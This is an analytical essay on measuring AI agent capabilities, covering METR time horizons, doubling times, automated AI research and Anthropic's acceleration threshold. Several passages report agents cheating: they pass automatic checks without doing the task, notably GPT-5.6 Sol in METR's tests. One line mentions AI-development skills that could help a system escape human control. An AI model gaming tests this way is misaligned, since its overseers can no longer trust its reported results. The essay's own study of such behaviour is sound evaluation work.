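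Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 would have an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 9% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. This model helps explain why long tasks are hard, but the real gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than the factor of three it predicts. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty.

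In METR's tests, GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learns which tasks its agent can do may therefore achieve a success rate well above 50%. Trying again would help only on the tasks with mixed results, about a third of the total.

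The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as the time an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task might take an agent half an hour. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem are therefore not a time horizon. Short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once.

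### What "reliably" meant

The 2026 Report's section on capabilities by 2030 shows that its half-hour figure is an 80% horizon. The figure is slightly higher than GPT-5's 25 minutes, probably because it comes from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added to its results on 19 November 2025, just before the cut-off for evidence. METR estimated this model's 50% horizon at 173 minutes. If its success curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about 32 minutes.

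Four months earlier, the First Key Update used the 50% success rate and reported that the length of tasks agents could finish had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Because the two publications used different success rates, comparing their headline figures directly could wrongly suggest that agents had become four times worse.

An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks will complete five in a row, with no one checking its work, only about 33% of the time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that 80% was probably too low for many professional uses without supervision. They also pointed out that people have fewer chances to catch an agent's mistakes, since it can act before anyone has read its output. They gave planning and booking travel as an example of a task that was still too complex, where a mistake might mean a ticket to the wrong city.

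Whether the 50% or the 80% success rate matters more depends on how the agent is used. An agent that often fails can still be worth trying first if its work is easy to check. If checking a two-hour task takes a programmer ten minutes, a 50% success rate cuts the programmer's average time from 120 minutes to 70. A low success rate may also be enough for someone trying to break into a computer system, because failed attempts can do the attacker little harm. The 80% horizon is therefore a sensible guide to how soon agents could work unsupervised, but it can understate how dangerous they are.

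### How fast the horizon has grown

A rise from 10 minutes to 30 in a year means the horizon doubled about every 7.6 months (12/log₂3). Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same pace over a much longer period. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days, or 6.8 months. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

The match is weaker than it looks, because the 2026 Report said "under 10 minutes". If the earlier horizon was really five minutes, the doubling time was 4.6 months. Other estimates also point to faster growth in recent years:

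| Source | Success rate | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 Report, over one year | 80% | at most 7.6 |
| First Key Update, over one year | 50% | at most 4.4 |
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 6.8 |
| METR's revised tasks, since 2023 | 50% | 4.3 |
| METR's revised tasks, since 2024 | 50% | 2.9 |

Bengio and colleagues used the seven-month doubling time to project that agents would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 or 2028 and several days by 2030, with an 80% success rate. The long trend was based on more data. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and they put little confidence in the faster rate. But the First Key Update had already reported growth at the faster rate, so the 2026 Report should have shown both. Starting from half an hour in November 2025, agents would reach eight-hour tasks in March 2028 if the horizon doubled every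 seven months, and in April 2027 if it doubled every 4.3 months.

Agents improved partly because they got better at recovering from mistakes. Bengio had described their difficulty with this as a weakness in 2024. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did this in two. However, o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 could do the easier tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

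The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that recent growth in time horizons is about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

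### Software tasks with clear answers

The most common objection to the time horizon is that nearly all the tasks it covers are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR agrees that the figures don't carry over directly to other fields. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The First Key Update noted that progress seemed about as fast in operating a computer by sight and in self-driving, although AI performed worse at both and the evidence was weaker.

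Each task also comes with complete instructions, and a program can mark the result. Ord pointed out that reinforcement learning is most effective on this kind of work, so the trend may be faster for such tasks than for work in general. Real projects often have unclear goals, limited resources and other people to deal with.

Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or the environment changed while the agent was working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. This is decent evidence that messiness shortens the time horizon without slowing its growth, but it is far from conclusive, because a program could grade even the messy tasks. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as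 a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Another problem is that the people METR timed were new to each project. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the code's maintainers did. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. By that ratio, a task at the limit of a two-hour horizon might take an experienced employee only 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. The difference in familiarity also helps explain how AI could have a horizon of about an hour in early 2025 and still slow down experts on code they knew well.

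METR's replies support the claim that agents are improving quickly at many kinds of work, but they give little reason to think that an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can do a day of an employee's work.

### Few long tasks and wide error bars

On 29 January 2026, five days before the 2026 Report came out, METR (2026) released a revised version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1. It had 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

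| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

These intervals are wide, although the new tasks narrowed some of them. The upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The new tasks also changed the estimates, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledged that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably differed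 slightly in difficulty.

METR's main defence is that most of the error affects all models in the same way. If the tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the growth from one model to the next stays about the same. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would equal only 3.3 doublings. That would shift the date for reaching a given task length by about two years at the old seven-month doubling time, or about one year at 3.6 months.

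An independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. It allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. Differences between the people METR timed could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because an average of successful attempts leaves out the people who found the task hardest. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look too short, which could change the doubling time as well, but this possible bias remains untested.

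### Why a threefold rise can mean different things

The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

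The curve was close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The 2026 Report's headline rise, from under 10 minutes to half an hour, falls almost entirely in this flat range, so a fairly small improvement in an agent could have produced it. Growth since then has been above half an hour, where each doubling takes a bigger improvement, so the faster pace of 2026 is more impressive than the same doubling time would have been two years earlier. Nguyen and Fithian question what a given multiple means, not the exponential trend itself, and suggest always showing the relationship between time and difficulty next to the horizons.

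They also found that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human completion time, so METR had used an expert's figure. This matters most for the longest tasks, which now determine the results for the best models.

### When agents outgrew the test

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, seventeen days after the 2026 Report came out. It first estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

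To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If the agent completes most of the longest tasks, the horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. A handful of tasks can then change the estimate by days.

Cheating made this worse, because some agents find a way to pass the automatic check without doing the task. METR uses software and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, and several people review them before it settles the score. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had passed the automatic check, according to Metavert.

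METR (2026) met an extreme case when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts, as R&D World reported:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

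The interval around the middle estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the best of the three rules for judging how useful an agent is, because a faked result doesn't get the task done. It may still understate the agent's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

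METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. The findings on cheating were unflattering to OpenAI, and there is little sign that these terms softened them. But METR depended on OpenAI for early access to the model, so its results are less independent than those of a test that anyone can run.

In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the report that Faisal cites, models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The account does not give the success rate, but METR's headline figures normally use 50%. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

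### How soon the half-hour figure was out of date

The half-hour figure was correct when the writing team finished collecting evidence, and it still held for the next important model, Opus 4.5. In December 2025, METR first estimated that model's 50% horizon at almost five hours and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. The first was nearly eleven times the second, a much wider gap than usual, because the model did well on some long tasks but still failed some short ones.

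Opus 4.6 almost certainly made the figure obsolete. Its 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, even if the gap between the two was as wide as Opus 4.5's, and about two and a half hours if the gap was the more usual fivefold. The figure was therefore too low by at least a factor of two within three weeks of publication.

By the same reasoning, a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 implies an 80% horizon of roughly four to eight hours. Agents would then have reached tasks of several hours shortly before the earliest date the 2026 Report projected. If the current pace continued, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) in about seven and a half months. Based on the long-term trend, Kwa and colleagues had expected this between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but they said it could come in 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

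The claim that AI cannot independently carry out multi-day projects no longer holds for software projects with clear instructions and results that can be checked automatically, but it holds up better for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2026 Report, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that researchers need to do much more work of this kind.

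## Whether AI will speed up AI research

Agents that can finish a week of software work can help build their successors. If each generation of models helps developers build the next one sooner, progress could keep accelerating, and past trends would be a poor guide to the coming years. The Interim Report gave this possibility one paragraph in 2024. The 2026 Report used it as its example of how progress might become dramatically faster before 2030.

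### From a paragraph to a main uncertainty

By May 2024, developers were using models to help write programs, improve prompts and produce training data. The Interim Report mentioned these uses and said their effect on the pace of progress was hard to predict. That was reasonable, because models at the time could write only short programs, and writing short programs is a small part of AI research.

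In a late note at the front of the 2025 Report, Bengio said the possible effect needed to be better understood. The main text gives some early measurements of AI doing research by itself, such as o1's partial progress on two of seven hard research problems. It also lists the ability to develop AI among the skills that could help a system escape human control. Neither the measurements nor the list shows how much faster people work with AI's help. This help matters sooner, because AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it.

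The 2026 Report said that progress could "accelerate dramatically (e.g. if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself)". AI was already speeding up AI research slightly when the report came out in February 2026. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models made work 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. It was unclear how large the effect would become.

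### The feedback loop

AI researchers think of a change to the training method, write the code, test it on small models, study the results and try the best ideas at a larger scale. The changes that work raise algorithmic efficiency, so a company gets a better model from the same chips. That model can then take over more of the research, and the process repeats.

Two things make it harder for AI to keep speeding up AI research. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. They also need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips can limit progress even if the researchers become more capable.

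A simple model combines these effects. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, L the amount of research work and C the compute available for experiments. Then

growth rate of A = k × L^α × C^(1−α) / A^β,

where k is a constant. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much research depends on work as opposed to compute. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the rate at which the same effort produces further gains.

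While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research work the same chips can do. L is then proportional to A, and with a fixed stock of chips the growth rate is proportional to A^(α−β). Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the one before:

| α | β | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes a year |
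|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 29% less | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 13% less | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | the same | 12 months |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 15% more | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 23% more | 28 months |

Growth speeds up when α is larger than β and slows when it is smaller. With the numbers in the top row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so it must stop holding at some point, presumably when researchers approach the limits of what the chips can do. In the bottom rows growth slows, but it would continue as long as companies kept adding chips.

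In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI looked for evidence on β by estimating how many times efficiency had doubled for each doubling of research effort in several kinds of software. For computer vision, the estimate was about 1.4, which makes β about 0.7. Automated research would then speed up if α were 0.8 and fade if α were 0.5. For the chess program Stockfish, the estimate was about 0.8, which makes β greater than 1, so growth would fade however little compute mattered. The estimates are very uncertain, and nobody knows which field is the best guide to research on language models.

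### Whether experiments hold research back

A single project illustrates the argument that compute will limit the loop. Suppose researchers spend six weeks of a ten-week project thinking and programming, and four waiting for experiments to finish. AI that did the thinking and programming a hundred times faster would cut the total to just over four weeks. The project could never go more than 2.5 times as fast, however good the AI became.

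This limit is stricter than the formula above, in which enough extra work can always make up for a lack of compute. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett supported this view in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), where they doubted that automating research alone would produce explosive progress. If they are right, AI research will speed up for a while, until the supply of chips holds it back.

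Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who was in the 2026 Report's writing group, argued the opposite in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI researchers could shorten the four weeks in the example by finding bugs before a run starts, stopping unpromising runs early and learning more from small models. Gains in efficiency also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

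The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle it with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis, research work could replace compute fairly easily, but it could hardly do so at all when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right, and the data came from a period when people did nearly all the research work.

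### Tests against human researchers

The best-known comparison between AI and human researchers is RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024. It has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, such as making a program for AI chips run faster or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. The researchers recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and a strong solution by METR scores 1, so people and agents get credit for partial progress.

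| Total time for each problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high |

The total time could be split between several attempts, and only the best one counted. Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helped most at the start, when an expert was still reading the code. The experts made better use of extra time because they learned from what had failed.

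OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, showed a similar pattern. Its task is to reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper from scratch. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but people who had doctorates or were studying for them overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours, the best of their three attempts met 41% of the requirements, compared with 27% for o1.

Anthropic has since reported much higher scores on narrow research tasks. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. AI is best at this part of research because the goal and the scoring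 method are fixed in advance.

A second experiment left more of the work to the agents. They studied whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model does worse when it learns from a weak supervisor than from correct answers, and researchers want to reduce that loss. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and a strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap between those scores. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97%.

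The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, although they cost only $18,000, or about $22 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which someone who thinks small experiments are a poor guide would expect.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It rated Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher chose badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has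 better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between the two models is more informative, as long as the judge doesn't favour suggestions from models like itself.

### How much AI helps the people doing the research

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and research tools, and in the second quarter the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that it still implies researchers were producing more than twice as much. As a rough illustration, if coding and everything else counted equally in a formula like the one above, eight times the code would give √8, or about 2.8, times the research. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of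 Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Anthropic also surveyed 130 research employees in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In an earlier survey about Opus 4.6, estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%, a range so wide that respondents may have interpreted the question differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar criticism and suggests asking employees who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means.

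METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and also found that the survey provided little evidence, because it was small and its questions were crude. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Programmers in METR's own trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, which is a good reason to doubt the survey. However, METR (2026) thinks its later estimate of the benefit is probably too low.

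A better approach is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

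METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

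| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

In Epoch AI's data, the pace of progress had already almost doubled around April 2024, so METR appears to have found a second acceleration.

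The figure of 1.4 is the best contrary evidence. METR gives two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its own scores the better guide. An acceleration by a factor of 1.4 would still be large, but well short of a doubling.

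Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate. Including unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace more likely, although outsiders cannot test them. Many people had not expected this finding. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

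A faster pace is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the 80% is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. For now, people still direct the research and AI speeds up their work. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

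Readers can check very little of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR could say when it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a list of the kinds of redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

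Anthropic's reason is plausible, because describing what makes training more efficient would help its competitors. But the missing evidence concerns the very factors that determine whether growth will speed up or fade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this.

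METR disclosed other weaknesses. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Its measurements cover tasks with clear answers, and scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to see.

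### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from both training compute and efficiency. Compute growth has not sped up, so any speedup in progress has to come from efficiency. At the 2025 Report's growth rates, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling the pace means 144-fold growth a year (12 × 12). If compute still grows fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold, about 3.3 times its old pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

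Research work is in turn only one input to efficiency. If it matters as much as compute for experiments (α = 0.5), making efficiency improve two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much research work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of help needed keeps rising. Cotra estimates that the help needed is now perhaps ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

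The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-reports of this kind have been unreliable and Cotra's figure depends heavily on α. Speeding up efficiency 2.5 times takes about three times the work if α is 0.8 and about 21 times the work if α is 0.3.

Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same reasoning, progress would slow again if AI's help stopped growing, because each gain makes the next one harder. A single year of faster progress is consistent with either a strengthening feedback loop or one that will fade. Researchers could tell them apart only by seeing whether the pace kept rising over several more generations of models.

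### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI development. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

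In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

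On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

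Expectations are worth counting as evidence because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had in the past noticed one only afterwards. But an expectation is weaker evidence than a measurement, and a company selling shares has an interest in describing its progress as fast, even if the law requires it to disclose risks. As Zinner notes, the filing also gives no size or date for the expected acceleration and does not name the models expected to cause it.

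## How the reports presented expert disagreement on the pace of progress

Experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance well before anyone had measured an acceleration in AI research. In the 2024 Interim Report, Bengio wrote that experts "variously support the possibility" of capabilities advancing "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". The 2025 Report described the same range of views. The 2026 Report added four scenarios for 2030 and some numerical forecasts, several of which are already out of date.

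### The three-way formula

Bengio did not define the three speeds or give dates for them. Progress had been rapid since 2019, when the leading language model could not always count to ten, so "slowly" could mean half the recent pace or almost no progress. An expert could also support a possibility while thinking it unlikely. For example, someone who gave a slowdown a 70% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance would support the possibility of both.

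The executive summary was slightly firmer. Bengio wrote there that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". The same person could also hold both of these views. To show a disagreement, he would have needed to give both groups' estimates for the same outcome, but he gave no estimates and did not say how many experts were in each group.

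The International AI Safety Report explained that experts disagreed about the pace of future progress because they interpreted recent progress differently. They agreed that larger models scored higher on tests, but disputed whether the models had become better at understanding and reasoning, and therefore whether making them even larger would lead to much more progress.

### Whether more scaling is enough

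The Interim Report cites *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper by Bengio himself, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others, for the view that developers could build systems that match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. People who hold this view think the gains in reasoning were real, and that getting there would take much more compute and perhaps some moderate conceptual innovations. The paper asks readers to take seriously the possibility that this will happen in many critical fields "within this decade or the next", so even the side expecting faster progress allowed that it could take until the late 2030s.

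The sceptics argued that deep learning, the method behind all these systems, lacks crucial parts of intelligence. Judea Pearl's *The Book of Why* emphasises cause and effect. A system can learn from weather records that a falling barometer precedes a storm, but it cannot learn from those records alone that moving the needle by hand won't bring rain.

Melanie Mitchell's objection is about common sense and learning a concept from a few examples. In 2023 she and two colleagues tested GPT-4 on grid puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". People solved over 90% of them, and GPT-4 solved about a third.

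Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AI needed a model of how the world behaves so it could predict what an action would do before taking it.

These researchers doubted that scaling alone would produce the missing abilities. If they were right, progress would depend on conceptual breakthroughs, which Bengio described as rare and unpredictable. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, was perhaps still the most important recent one. A good new idea might also take years to spread, because companies have built their hardware, software and working habits around the old ones.

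Even rare breakthroughs can be fairly likely over a few years. If one as important as the Transformer came along at random, once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in any five years would be about 39%. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD. They thought it might be reasonable to expect further innovations of that importance within five years.

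Bengio added that the two positions were "not necessarily incompatible". The models of 2024 reasoned worse than most people, but each generation was better than the last, and researchers were already working on step-by-step reasoning and on agents. Later developments supported his view. Reasoning models kept the Transformer but added large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which believers in scaling can call a moderate innovation and sceptics can call the kind of breakthrough that was missing.

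A better test of the two positions would have been to ask which tasks AI would still fail at in two years if the sceptics were right. The sceptics' predictions would have done badly on abstract puzzles. Seven months after the Interim Report, an early version of o3 solved at least three-quarters of a set much like Mitchell's. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning needed a wholly new approach to produce novel ideas. The sceptics' predictions would have done better on tasks that require learning on the job, since AI still struggles with work that depends on knowing an organisation. LeCun remains a sceptic, and left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

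Hobbs and colleagues described a newer form of the same dispute. Some researchers argue that models mostly memorise and interpolate, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, progress should reach a limit. Others have studied the internal workings of models and found that models form abstract concepts and use them to make predictions. But models still made mistakes in systematic reasoning on problems that differed from their training data, and neither side had settled the question by late 2025.

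The Interim Report's writers and advisers were closer to one side of this argument. Bengio, scientific lead Sören Mindermann and four of the report's senior advisers had co-written the 2023 paper. Pearl, Mitchell and LeCun did not contribute to the report, and some of the works it cites for their views date from around 2018, years before ChatGPT. This doesn't seem to have biased the text much. The report gives the sceptics' arguments more space than their opponents' and presents neither position as stronger.

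### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a view that the three-way formula doesn't cover. Narayanan was a senior adviser for the Interim Report and the 2026 Report, and Kapoor was in the 2026 writing group. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't mean that AI is trivial.

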